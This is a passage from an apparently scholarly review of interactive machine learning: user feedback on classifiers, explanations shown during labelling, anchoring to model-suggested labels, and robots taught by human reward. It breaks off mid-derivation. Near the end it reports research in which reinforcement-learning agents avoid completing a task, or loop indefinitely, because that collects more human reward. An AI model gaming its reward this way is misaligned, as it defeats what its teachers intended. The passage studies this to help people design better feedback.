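Alice can see where a language model puts Bob's next hockey message, but she can't easily see how her instruction affects the rest of her mail. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) suspected that interactive tools make this problem worse, because they show people one item or score at a time and invite an immediate response. To test this, they asked people to choose which words a classifier should use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. On average, people's choices did not improve the classifier.

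### Keeping and removing words

The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It started with about 6,460 features, which were the words and two- and three-word phrases in its training reviews, except for extremely rare or extremely common ones. Each participant judged 56 single words. Marking a word as relevant left the model unchanged, but if they marked it as irrelevant, the program removed the word and retrained the model before showing the next one.

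For each word, participants saw ten snippets from reviews that contained it, along with the model's F1 scores with and without the word.

Wu and colleagues split the reviews into three sets. The program trained each participant's model on 400 reviews and used another 100, the development set, to calculate the scores it displayed. The researchers used a further 2,500, the test set, only to compare the model before and after the 56 decisions. They needed a separate test set because a model can overfit the development set when someone repeatedly makes choices based on development-set scores.

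### What people based their decisions on

Before using a real classifier, Wu and colleagues studied how 100 paid online crowdworkers made these decisions. The researchers invented the scores so that they sometimes contradicted common sense. For example, the score was 52 if the participant kept "amazing" and 94 if they removed it, while for "life" it was 96 if they kept the word and 58 if they removed it.

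The scores affected people's choices, but the emotional strength of the word had about three times the effect. A good score alone was usually not enough to make someone keep a word. People also took longer to decide when the score and the word's meaning conflicted.

The study gave the real classifier to 25 machine learning practitioners, students and researchers who had taken a course in the subject or built models. They weighed scores and meanings much as the crowdworkers had, but were more consistent with one another. Afterwards they rated the importance of a word's meaning at 4.24 out of 5 and the importance of its score at 1.96.

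They had good reason to distrust the score. Removing one of the 6,460 features changed it by four or five percentage points on average, but on 100 reviews that is only a handful of predictions. Training a random forest also involves random choices, so retraining can change the score even if the words stay the same.

### What happened to the models

The practitioners removed about 28 of the 56 words on average. The average F1 score on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, so they appeared to be making progress. On the test set it fell from 0.774 to 0.763.

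Wu and colleagues report that this fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.230) and that the 95% confidence interval for the change included zero. But the published figures are not quite consistent, because an average change of −0.011 with a standard deviation of 0.019 across 25 people would normally give an interval of about −0.019 to −0.003, which excludes zero. So the feedback may have done a little harm or none, but there is no sign that it helped.

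Some people did finish with a better model. Wu and colleagues looked for something these people had in common, including the order of their words, how many they kept and their choices on particular words, but found nothing. Even the successful models repeatedly got better and worse over the 56 decisions, and the researchers attribute the differences between people largely to chance.

### How a sensible correction can do harm

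In *A Case Study of Explaining Unintuitive Features in Sentiment Classification*, Qu, Arguello and Wang give an example of a word that could easily mislead someone. The word "problems" is a sign of a positive product review, presumably because satisfied customers often write that they had no problems.

Suppose a classifier marks a complaint about a kettle as positive, partly because it contains "problems". The user thinks this is absurd and removes the word. The classifier now marks the complaint as negative, and the displayed score may go up a little. But the word also helped the classifier recognize reviews from satisfied customers who had "no problems", and it now marks some of those as negative without the user seeing it. If one of them comes up later, the user may correct it by changing another word, which causes new mistakes in other reviews. The model's performance can go up and down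 like this indefinitely, although each correction seems reasonable.

Wu and colleagues distinguish two mistakes users can make here. Over-confident users trust their own knowledge too much, so they remove the word "problems" even though the data show that it is useful. Over-reliant users trust the displayed score too much. If removing a word makes no real difference, the scores with and without it differ only by chance. A user who always keeps whichever version scores higher will tend to see the development score rise, but the model will be no better on new reviews.

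Although the rising development score and falling test score suggest over-reliance, the practitioners said they had paid little attention to the score, and their choices support this. Only about 14 of the 28 words they removed were ones that the score suggested removing, compared with about 13 if they had ignored it completely. A weak influence can add up over 56 decisions, but these figures don't show how much of the result came from each mistake.

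### Simulated users

To see whether the result depended on the task's details, Wu and colleagues ran 97,200 simulations. Some simulated users kept a change only if it raised the development score, some judged changes only by the emotional strength of the words, and others weighed both, as the practitioners had. They worked on film reviews, tweets or spam, with three types of classifier. Each simulated user stopped after rejecting 1,000 changes in a row.

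None of these ways of deciding had a reliable effect on the test score. It also did not matter whether the simulated users deleted features, replaced single words with phrases, or concentrated on the worst mistakes. Wu and colleagues had expected fixing individual mistakes to work worst and phrases to work best, since "destroy terrorism" and "destroy the movie" express different feelings.

The amount of data did make a difference:

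| Items for training and development | Effect on test F1 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | gain (p < 0.001) | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | no significant change (p = 0.359) | 0.013 |
| 5,000 | loss (p < 0.001) | 0.009 |

A person's knowledge of language can make up for what a classifier hasn't seen when there is little training data. As the data grows, the classifier has better evidence about which words matter, and the person's choices are more likely to make it less accurate. This may help explain why word feedback improved EluciDebug so quickly, since it started with only ten training messages.

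The simulations produced a slight gain on film reviews (p = 0.044) and losses on tweets and spam, so simulated users did not exactly reproduce the practitioners' result even on the same kind of review. Feedback also helped classifiers with extremely strong regularisation, a setting that keeps a model simple to prevent overfitting, but these classifiers performed poorly both before and after the feedback. The size of the dataset affected the final score much more than the choice of words did, and Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling more items may be a better use of people's time.

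### What the practitioners did not know

The practitioners presumably understood F1 scores and overfitting. But they did not know which features this forest relied on, which other features would take over if they removed a word, or how their earlier removals had changed its answers, and the program did not show them. A person can therefore understand machine learning in general without having a sound mental model of a particular learner in its current state, and here that general understanding did not lead to useful feedback.

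This fits the claim that uninformed feedback wastes effort, but it doesn't show that informed feedback would have done better. Wu and colleagues did not measure participants' mental models or include a group that could see how the classifier worked. They acknowledge that explanations might have changed the feedback people gave.

Even someone with a perfect mental model might not have improved the classifier much. Participants could remove at most 56 of the 6,460 features, less than 1%. Removing a word such as "great" also left phrases containing it, such as "a great film", in the model. The program had chosen the 56 words because they were the most informative in the training reviews, so the best strategy may have been to keep nearly all of them, but participants removed half.

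Wu and colleagues studied one kind of feedback on one kind of task, with participants who had no personal stake in the result, and they say they are not arguing against interactive machine learning in general. People might have paid more attention to the score if they had cared about the classifier or had worked on something less familiar than language, such as the technical data attached to images. The classifier also applied every decision to remove a word, however doubtful. The researchers suggest treating such decisions as uncertain evidence, showing people how well the whole model performs before asking for changes, and having them check the training data and analyse errors instead of adjusting single words.

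### The same suggestions with two update rules

An earlier study shows that the effect of feedback depends heavily on how the learner uses it. In *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems* (Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, 2009), 13 students without a computer science background looked at printed emails from the energy company Enron, each with a predicted folder and an explanation. They could write on the paper, draw circles or say what the program should do differently. They made 331 comments and suggestions, more than half of them about adding or removing words.

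The students were more accurate than the program but not always right. They disagreed with its choice of folder 28% of the time. Judging by where the emails' original owner had filed them, the students were right to disagree in 22% of all cases and wrong in 6%.

Stumpf and colleagues then tested the students' suggestions as constraints on a naive Bayes classifier that sorted emails into two folders, one for personal messages and one for company news. If a student had rejected a word or reduced its importance, the classifier could no longer use it. If a student had said a word was important for a folder, the classifier had to count it in favour of that folder, and more strongly than the most informative words the student had not chosen.

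When students saw explanations based on keywords, their suggestions made the classifier about 5% less accurate, on average, than one that learned only from their folder corrections. When the explanations showed a similar email, the drop was about 3%. With the keyword suggestions, the classifier did worse for ten of the 13 students.

Stumpf and colleagues found several reasons why the feedback did not help. Students often chose obvious words that the classifier had already learned, such as "enron" for the company news folder. Some chose too few words to affect its decisions. Other suggestions constrained the classifier too tightly, so it gave words weights that fitted the emails less well. Making the constraints softer or harder made very little difference to accuracy.

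Stumpf and colleagues then used the same suggestions in a variant of co-training. In ordinary co-training, two classifiers look at different features of the same unsorted emails, such as the addresses and the words, and the emails they classify most confidently become new training examples. In this variant, the student's list of important words for each folder replaced one of the classifiers. The list could now influence which emails the other classifier learned from, but could not set the weight it gave to a word.

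With the keyword suggestions, this improved accuracy for 11 of the 13 students (p = 0.0057), and it helped most when their folder corrections alone had produced a poor classifier. With the suggestions from the other type of explanation, it improved accuracy for 7 of 12, which was not significant. Co-training without the students' words did not help, so the extra emails alone cannot explain the gain.

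The students' understanding and feedback were the same in both experiments. Only the update rule changed, and that turned the feedback from harmful to helpful. A user's mental model therefore cannot fully determine how well their feedback works. The study was small, however, and these tests used feedback from at most 11 emails per student. The students also gave their feedback on paper, so they never saw its effects and could not undo a bad suggestion.

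### Ordinary people's words and ideal words

Das, Moore and colleagues (2013), in *End-User Feature Labeling*, asked 43 people with no background in machine learning to choose words for sorting internet messages into four topics: computers, things for sale, medicine and outer space. Each person had 12 minutes to read 24 messages and highlight any text that would help a program recognise the topic. They chose about eight features per topic on average. The researchers compared these with "ideal" words, chosen by calculating which words best distinguished the topics across the whole labelled collection. No real user could do this, so the ideal words give a rough upper limit on what such feedback can achieve.

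Ideal words can help a lot when training data are scarce. With 24 training messages, ten ideal words per topic raised a naive Bayes classifier's average F1 score from 0.64 to 0.82. The participants' words also improved all the classifiers that learned only from labelled messages, but less than the ideal words did, by up to about 0.1.

People tended to choose words related in meaning to the topic, which is often a good guide but not always. The best word for recognising messages about medicine was "writes", and nobody chose it. On average, the participants' choices were less than half as informative as the ideal ones. The problem was that they did not know the data. Explaining the algorithm alone would not solve this, because someone could understand naive Bayes perfectly and still not know that "writes" was common in the medical messages.

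But about 40% of the features people chose were ones the program did not have, including phrases such as "space shuttle" and pairs such as "cold" with "flu". Adding these improved the classifiers slightly. The practitioners in the film review study could only keep or remove words from a fixed list, so they could not add features like these.

Feedback sometimes made classifiers worse when they also learned from unlabelled messages. One method used people's words to predict the topics of those messages and then trained on its predictions, so a poorly chosen word could affect many training examples. It did worse with the participants' words than the same type of classifier did without any word feedback. Another method did worse still, because it relied entirely on the participants' words for guidance. Both had performed well on the same messages when given ideal words. A third method, which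 Das and colleagues had designed themselves, improved with the participants' words, so using unlabelled messages does not always cause this problem.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can also mislead a learner because people repeat what it has just shown them. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (Daee, Peltola and colleagues, 2017) calls this double use of data. The learner finds an accidental pattern in its training data and shows it to a user. The user takes the pattern into account when giving feedback, and the learner treats that feedback as independent confirmation of the pattern.

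Their experiment used 500 reviews of kitchen products to train a model that predicts star ratings. Forty-eight people used sliders from 0 to 1 to estimate how likely each of 70 keywords was to be relevant to the rating. The researchers excluded three who had skipped most of the questions or rushed through them. The sliders started at zero for 23 of the remaining participants and at the model's own estimates for the other 22.

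People who saw the model's estimates gave answers closer to them. For example, the model estimated the relevance of "heavy" at 0.20. People who saw this estimate rated the word 0.36 on average, while those who didn't rated it 0.52. Across all the keywords, the average correlation between a person's answers and the model's estimates was 0.46 for people who saw the estimates and 0.33 for those who didn't.

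Daee and colleagues correct for this by assuming that people rationally combine what they already know with the estimate on the screen. The learner can then work backwards to find what each person added:

new evidence = odds given by the person / odds shown by the model,

where the odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). If the model shows 0.9 and the person leaves the slider there, both odds are 9 and the new evidence is 1, which means that the answer adds nothing. A learner that instead treats this 0.9 as independent evidence multiplies the two odds to get 81, and its estimate rises to 0.99 although nobody has told it anything new.

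The correction also gives more weight to feedback that disagrees with the model. The model estimated the relevance of "good" at only 0.26, and people who saw this estimate gave it 0.71 on average. If we consider only this word, a learner that treats 0.71 as independent evidence ends up at 0.46, while a learner that applies the correction ends up at 0.71.

Without any feedback, the model's average squared error on new reviews was 1.835. Taking people's answers at face value reduced this to 1.749 for those whose sliders started at zero and 1.744 for those who saw the estimates. The correction reduced the second figure to 1.705, and the model improved for all 22 people.

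Using the data twice did not make feedback harmful in this experiment. Even the uncorrected answers reduced the error by about 5%, which counts against any general claim that word feedback fails. The model used the answers to adjust probabilities and did not have to delete words, and people gave all their feedback in a single round, with no score to try to improve. The correction may also help for reasons other than removing repetition, perhaps by giving more weight to disagreement. It improved results even for the ten of the 22 people who said they had not paid much attention to the estimates, though by less on average.

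The method reverses the usual advice by giving the learner a model of the user. People didn't need to know that repeating an estimate could cause overfitting, because the designers had allowed for it. But the correction relies on people using the estimates rationally, and Daee and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead stay too close to the first number they see.

### Newer systems

Many researchers still assume, as *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* does, that feedback can improve a model considerably over time. Depending on the system, however, a correction may affect only the item in front of the user. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a review of tools for outlining objects in images, points out that a person can improve an outline with extra clicks without changing the underlying model. Segment Anything, a widely used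 model, works this way. The review therefore recommends recording separately whether a correction changes one outline, adapts the system to one image or trains a model for later use.

Narrow corrections can also fail when people revise a language model's written instructions. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) tested a tool that collects a model's mistakes and revises its instructions to prevent them. The full version works out the reason for each correction and checks the revision on similar cases. A version without these steps raised accuracy on new examples only from 0.403 to 0.428. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* concludes that revisions based on reasons generalise better than fixes for particular cases. The result is tentative because there were only 20 new examples.

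*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (2025) reports better results from a different kind of feedback. Participants saw a map of how a classifier grouped its data and could rearrange the map during training. This changed the model's overall organisation rather than single features, much as Wu and colleagues had recommended. The first rearrangement often raised accuracy considerably, and the classifier needed less training to reach a satisfactory level. The worst result on one of the two datasets came from a participant who changed strategy partway through. However, the study measured accuracy on the same validation data it used during training and had no separate test set, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to new data.

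## Explanations shown while labelling, and the false impressions they can leave

Active learning normally doesn't show annotators what the learner has learned, so several research groups have added the learner's prediction, and the reasons for it, to each question. In their experiments, explanations clearly change how much people trust a model and how often they agree with it. It is much less certain whether explanations give people a correct mental model or lead to better labels.

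### How CAIPI asks and learns

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) calls this approach explanatory interactive learning. The paper's version, CAIPI, uses a program called LIME to produce local explanations, each of which accounts for a single prediction.

To explain why a classifier put a message in the junk folder, LIME makes many copies of the message with some words missing and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of words that gives nearly the same outputs, by minimising

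sum over all copies of closeness × (classifier's output − simple model's output)².

Copies that resemble the original message count more, so the simple model only has to be accurate for similar messages. This model is limited to a few words, and their weights are the explanation. Because the copies are random, LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction. Teso and Kersting therefore ran it ten times and kept the words or image parts that appeared most often.

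A round of CAIPI goes as follows:

1. The learner selects an unlabelled item, typically one it is uncertain about.
2. It predicts the label, and LIME explains the prediction.
3. The annotator checks both. If the label is wrong, they correct it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, they mark the irrelevant part.
4. CAIPI makes copies of the item in which the marked part is different and the label is the same.
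5. The learner retrains on the item and its copies.

### A wolf in the snow

Teso and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the photo, as there was in the wolf photos it was trained on. An annotator would notice that mistake. But if the photo shows a wolf in the snow, the classifier gives the right answer for the wrong reason, and an annotator who sees only the answer will confirm it.

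Suppose the training data has ten wolves, all in snow, and ten huskies, all on grass. A rule based on snow gets all 20 right, while one based on muzzle shape gets 18 right because two of the animals are facing away. The learner uses whichever rule fits more examples, so it uses snow. It then selects a photo of another wolf in the snow for labelling, this one with its muzzle clearly visible. The annotator confirms the label but marks the snow as irrelevant, and CAIPI makes copies of the photo with other backgrounds, all labelled "wolf".

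| Training data | Snow rule correct | Muzzle rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 original photos | 20 | 18 |
| With the new photo | 21 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| With the new photo and one altered copy | 21 of 22 | 20 of 22 |
| With the new photo and three altered copies | 21 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Giving only the label strengthens the wrong rule. One altered copy isn't enough to change the learner's choice, but three are. The result also depends on how CAIPI fills in the background. One option is to copy the area from other training examples with the same label, which here would only put more snow behind the wolf.

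Teso and Kersting tested the method on photos of clothing. They added a small patch to the images, and its shade indicated the type of garment in the training images but was random in the test images. A neural network trained on these images got 48% of the test images right. With one altered copy of every training image, it got 82% right, and with more copies it passed 85%. The copies helped, but the corrections were simulated, always right, and covered the whole training set, whereas a person would correct far fewer images and make some mistakes.

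The effect of corrections also depends on the learner. In another simulation, two rules about coloured squares fitted all the labels equally well, so only corrections to the explanations could show which one the teacher meant. These corrections moved a classifier designed to rely on few features towards the intended rule, but had little effect on a similar classifier that wasn't designed that way.

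Even a careful correction can be ambiguous. Teso and colleagues point out that when an explanation highlights a red sports car, it doesn't show whether the model is responding to the colour, to sports cars or to cars in general. An annotator who marks the car as irrelevant may be rejecting the wrong one.

### What 17 students believed

Teso and Kersting also gave a questionnaire to 17 undergraduates from a deep learning course. It showed a system learning to recognise small black-and-white images whose two top corners were white. The students saw the same five predictions, the first three wrong and the last two right, in three versions: without explanations, with explanations that eventually highlighted the top corners, and with explanations that never did.

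Six students thought the system had learned the correct rule when they saw no explanations, compared with eleven when the explanations ended up correct and two when they did not. Explanations can therefore reveal that a model is right for the wrong reason, which the predictions alone could not do here. But the students judged the system without correcting it. Since the predictions were identical each time, the results also show how readily people believe explanations, probably including misleading ones.

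### When the learner chooses what to explain

Accurate explanations can also mislead, because an active learner shows them only for the items it selects for labelling. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, call the resulting false impression narrative bias. It arises when a model's predictions for some kind of item are wrong but made with high confidence. The learner selects items whose predictions are uncertain, so it never selects items of that kind, and the annotator never sees how badly the model handles them.

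Suppose someone is training a junk filter on 1,000 stored messages. Half are good, and the rest are junk, with 100 each about prize draws, fake invoices, diet pills, loans and dating sites. The filter's first examples of junk are all prize draws. Its predictions are uncertain only for messages that mention prizes, including some good ones about things like the school raffle, so it selects 20 of those for the person to label. Half of the 20 are junk. The filter misclassifies two of the junk messages and two of the good ones, all near the beginning. Its predictions for the rest of the 20 are right, and its explanations list sensible words such as "winner" and "claim".

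By then it sorts all the prize draws and all the good messages correctly. It also lets through the other 400 junk messages.

| | The 20 messages shown | All 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| F1 score | 0.80 | 0.33 |

Popordanoska and colleagues define the bias as

average error on the items shown − true error of the final model,

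which is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 here. A negative value means that the questions make the model look better than it is. The annotator's impression is even more favourable than this average suggests, because the last mistake was a while ago. Every explanation may have been sound, but together they were far from complete.

Popordanoska and colleagues demonstrate the problem with 100 red points in 25 clusters, scattered among 941 blue points. The learner starts with examples from only a few of the clusters. After 140 queries, it still mostly selects points around the clusters it has already found, and it has missed most of the others.

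### Letting the user find the mistakes

In their remedy, explanatory guided learning, the user chooses the examples. After each update, the program summarises the whole model in a few rules (a global explanation), and the user looks for a case that a rule gets wrong. For the junk filter, the summary might be "if a message mentions a prize, it is junk; otherwise it is good". Anyone who has received a fake invoice can see that the second half is wrong and supply one as a counterexample. In the researchers' own example, a rule predicts that hepatitis patients aged 39 to 48 with one enzyme above a certain level will die. A doctor could quickly judge whether that makes sense.

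They argue that showing the summary would not be enough if the learner still chose the questions, because it would keep choosing the wrong items. Their theoretical argument builds on Dasgupta and colleagues' result that a teacher who can test the learner on every item needs relatively few examples. The same kind of guarantee holds when the teacher sees a summary instead of the full model, but the final error may be as high as twice the largest possible disagreement between a model and its summary. For example, if the rules can describe the model wrongly on up to 10% of items, the final error may be as high as 20%.

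The experiments used simulated users, who knew all the correct labels and usually picked a mistake covered by the worst rule. On the coloured points, guided learning had an average F1 score of 0.70, compared with 0.55 and 0.52 for two kinds of active learning. A third method, in which the user supplied equal numbers of examples from each class without seeing any explanation, scored 0.47.

On 15 real data sets the advantage was much smaller, and guided learning was best or tied for best on eight. The researchers then made versions of the same data with hidden groups of serious mistakes, where guided learning should have done particularly well. It was best or tied on seven of these. On the banknote version it scored 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the better kind of active learning.

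Popordanoska and colleagues also report that guided learning had the least narrative bias on every data set, but this is little evidence that it gives people a better picture of the model. They measured the bias as the F1 score on the chosen examples minus the score on test data, so a positive number means that the examples make the model look better than it is. Their simulated users looked for mistakes, so the score on the chosen examples was often zero, and the bias was then minus the test score. For some of the altered data sets, the table lists biases above 10, although two F1 scores cannot differ by more than 1, possibly because the hidden mistakes were given a heavy weight.

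The same table suggests that narrative bias is less common than the junk filter example might imply. On 11 of the 15 unaltered data sets, both kinds of active learning made the model look worse than it was, as expected, since they select difficult cases. Bias that made the model look better than it was appeared mainly where the researchers had planted groups of confident mistakes. Such mistakes also occur in practice, especially when one category is rare or the data change over time.

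A simpler safeguard would be to check some items at random. Of 20 random messages from the mailbox above, the filter would get about eight wrong, which would be enough to correct the false impression. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, object that a separate set of test items conveys less than a global explanation. They are right, since a score doesn't show what to fix. They acknowledge that global explanations take more effort to understand, and suggest showing one only occasionally, for instance when the user's feedback is having little effect on the model.

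### Judging incomes with the model's help

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways of asking real annotators for labels. Thirty-six online workers judged from census profiles whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve saw only the profile. Another 12 also saw the model's prediction, which they accepted or rejected. The last 12 saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that had contributed most to it, such as occupation and marital status.

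Everyone first practised on 20 profiles with the answers revealed. They then labelled 20 profiles for a model that had just started learning and 20 for one that had learned from 200 correct labels, in random order. The models retrained after every label.

| | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: labels correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
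| Early model: labels agreeing with the model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Early model: final accuracy | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model: labels correct | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Late model: labels agreeing with the model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Late model: final accuracy | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

The explanations did not produce better models. People who had done well in the practice round gave more accurate labels when they saw the reasons along with the prediction than when they saw only the prediction, while people who had done badly gave less accurate ones (p = 0.03 for the difference between these effects). Those who had done badly were also more likely to accept a wrong prediction if it came with reasons (p = 0.05).

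Ghai and colleagues call this anchoring: people's judgement stays too close to the one they have been shown. It is a particular problem in active learning, because the learner requests labels for the cases where its predictions are least reliable. An annotator who accepts a wrong prediction also returns the learner's mistake to it as a label, much like the repeated evidence that Daee and colleagues corrected for.

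The explanations did help people judge how far to trust the model. Those who saw them rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late one at 2.99. This rise differed significantly from the change among people who saw only profiles (p = 0.03). Narrative bias probably didn't distort these ratings much. Popordanoska and colleagues used the same census data as one of their 15 data sets, and there active learning made the model look worse than it was.

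People who saw explanations also commented on a wider range of features. Those who saw only predictions wrote mostly about occupation, which was often not what the model relied on most. But some people misread the explanation chart. One complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000", although the model had predicted less. The chart included a bar for the low proportion of high earners overall, and this had outweighed the other factors.

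These results are tentative because each group had only 12 people and there were many combinations of group, personal characteristic and outcome to test. Ghai and colleagues did not ask participants to predict what the model would do, so the study measured their trust and their labels but not their mental models. The models learned only from the labels and not from the participants' comments, most of which were requests for a feature to count more or less.

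### More confidence and more agreement

Larger and more recent experiments confirm that people tend to follow a model's suggestions, even when these come without explanations. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, most of them about vaccination during the pandemic. Some saw labels suggested by a language model (GPT-4 or Llama 3.1), and others saw none.

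GPT-4's suggested labels did not save annotators time. Annotators who saw them felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but did no better on questions that checked basic understanding. Without seeing the suggestions, a majority of annotators independently chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested for the vaccination excerpts. Among annotators who saw them, this rose to between 81% and 87%. Use of one label, for people who based their decision on data, rose from four to 19 times in 200 excerpts.

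This can mislead the model's developers as well as the annotators. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The task was subjective, so some of GPT-4's suggestions may have been reasonable labels that people had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues nevertheless warn against using such labels to evaluate the model that suggested them.

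Explanations can strengthen the effect. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people who saw a language model's explanations while labelling agreed more with its labels, and therefore with one another, than people who did not. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of good labels, but these annotators may have agreed only because they had read the same explanations. The annotators in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025) said that a model's labels and explanations were extremely helpful and that they felt more confident. Given the results of Schroeder and colleagues, such opinions are poor evidence that the labels improved.

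Pesenti measured corrections to explanations directly. Participants saw blurred photos with a box showing where the model had supposedly found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, their final boxes covered 80% of the correct area on average when the model's box was right and 69% when it was wrong. Anchoring could explain this gap, but so could the fact that someone who confirms a correct box gets a perfect score without placing anything. Everyone saw a box, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have located the faces better without one.

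The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from a task without any training. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the model's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, more than the model alone. With explanations, people accepted more of the model's correct answers (89.2%, against 62.5%) and more often answered correctly when it was wrong (47.5%, against 27.5%). So explanations do not always make people more gullible, although people who saw them still got more than half of the questions wrong when the model was wrong.

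The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an argument against the text, whereas a bar chart about somebody's income gives the reader nothing to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model's answers whether or not they were right, and an argument that explanations rarely help unless people can use them to verify the answer. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, reports that people may treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and even AI experts can trust numbers too much.

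### Testing what people understand

Confidence is a poor measure of a mental model, as AuPair's untaught users showed. A more direct test is forward simulation, in which people predict what the model will do with a new item. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a task where general knowledge does not help, so people can do better than chance only by learning something about the model's rule. It separately records how well they think they understand the model. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) adds counterfactual simulation, in which people change a feature of an item so that the model will give a different answer.

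Someone who has seen only the junk filter's 20 questions will probably predict that it puts fake invoices in the junk folder. Someone who has read its two-part rule will correctly predict that it lets them through, and will also know that this is a mistake. A forward simulation test would reveal this difference only if it included kinds of messages that were not in the questions, because both people would do well on the kinds that were.

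Predicting a model's answer is also different from judging whether the answer is right, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* points out. People who are better at the first can even be worse at the second. In a study by Nourani and colleagues, which Pesenti summarises, people who saw a system do well at first tended to form a more accurate mental model of it, but they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes of their own.

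*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests how well people predict a language model's behaviour before and after they see the model's explanation of it. The same design would suit explanatory interactive learning if it also tested whether annotators can predict how a correction will change the model, as AuPair's multiple-choice test did. An annotator could know how the wolf classifier uses snow, and predict all its answers, without knowing that one altered photo will leave it unchanged and three will fix it.

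## Teaching robots by reward and by example

Few people start with an idea of how a junk filter learns, but many teach a robot the way they would teach a child, a dog or a colleague. Whether this works depends on how the robot's algorithm uses a reward or a demonstration, which can be quite different from what the teacher expects.

### How a robot learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent (here the robot, or the program that controls it) receives a number, the reward, after each action it tries. It looks for a policy, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later.

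Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. After every step, it updates the estimate for the action the agent has just taken:

new value = old value + α × (reward + discount × best value available next − old value).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. An action can gain value because a reward follows it directly or because it leads to a situation where the agent can get rewards later.

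Normally an engineer writes a formula that calculates the rewards. In Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game in which a simulated robot learns to bake a cake, the player gives the rewards instead. Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) used the game in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* to find out whether people give the kind of reward the algorithm needs.

Players dragged the mouse one way to reward the robot and the other way to punish it, and a longer drag made the reward or punishment larger. They could also attach the feedback to a particular object. The instructions said that players could not tell the robot what to do next, but according to Amershi and colleagues, some tried anyway. For instance, when the robot was in position to pick up an empty bowl, they rewarded the bowl before the robot had touched it.

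The algorithm applied such rewards to actions the robot had already taken. Suppose the robot has just put down a spoon, and the player gives the bowl a reward of 1 to encourage the robot to pick up the bowl next. The algorithm raises the value of putting down the spoon and leaves the value of picking up the bowl unchanged. The player knows what the robot should do next but misunderstands what the reward will do.

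Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a separate way to direct the robot's attention to an object. According to CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, the robot needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task when players could give this guidance as well as rewards, and it spent less time in unhelpful situations. This improvement did not require teaching the players about reinforcement learning.

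In another version, the robot looked at the objects it might use before acting, and looked for longer when it was less certain what to do. Players who could see this gave more of their guidance when the robot was uncertain and less when it wasn't. They could learn something about the robot's current state from its gaze, which is useful even to someone who doesn't know how the update works.

Players also gave more rewards than punishments. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone found the same tendency and showed that it can lead an agent to avoid its goal, because reaching the goal can end the task and therefore the rewards. For example, an agent that receives an average of 0.5 per step can collect a discounted total of 5 by continuing forever, so it will not finish the task for a final reward of 2. One remedy is to make the agent consider only immediate rewards. Knox and Stone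 later developed a method that learned from long-term human reward, and agents trained with it performed better in unfamiliar situations.

### Praise that keeps a dog out of the house

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, studied how people teach a virtual dog to follow a path around a garden to a house, on a grid of nine tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 moves, supposedly by 24 different dogs, and responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats.

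Fifteen of them mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Both patterns make sense as messages to a dog that is trying to work out what its owner wants. But 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that would let a dog earn a net reward by walking in a circle. One six-step loop that never reached the house earned an average total of +1.20, on a scale where treats counted as 1 and praise as 0.5.

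A simpler case shows why such a loop can be better than finishing. Suppose an owner gives +1 for each step towards the house, including the last, and −0.5 for each step back. The dog is one step from the house, and the discount is 0.9. If it goes in, it gets 1 and the lesson ends. If it steps back, it loses 0.5, then gains 1 for stepping forward again, and is back where it started, two steps later. The value *V* of doing this forever is therefore

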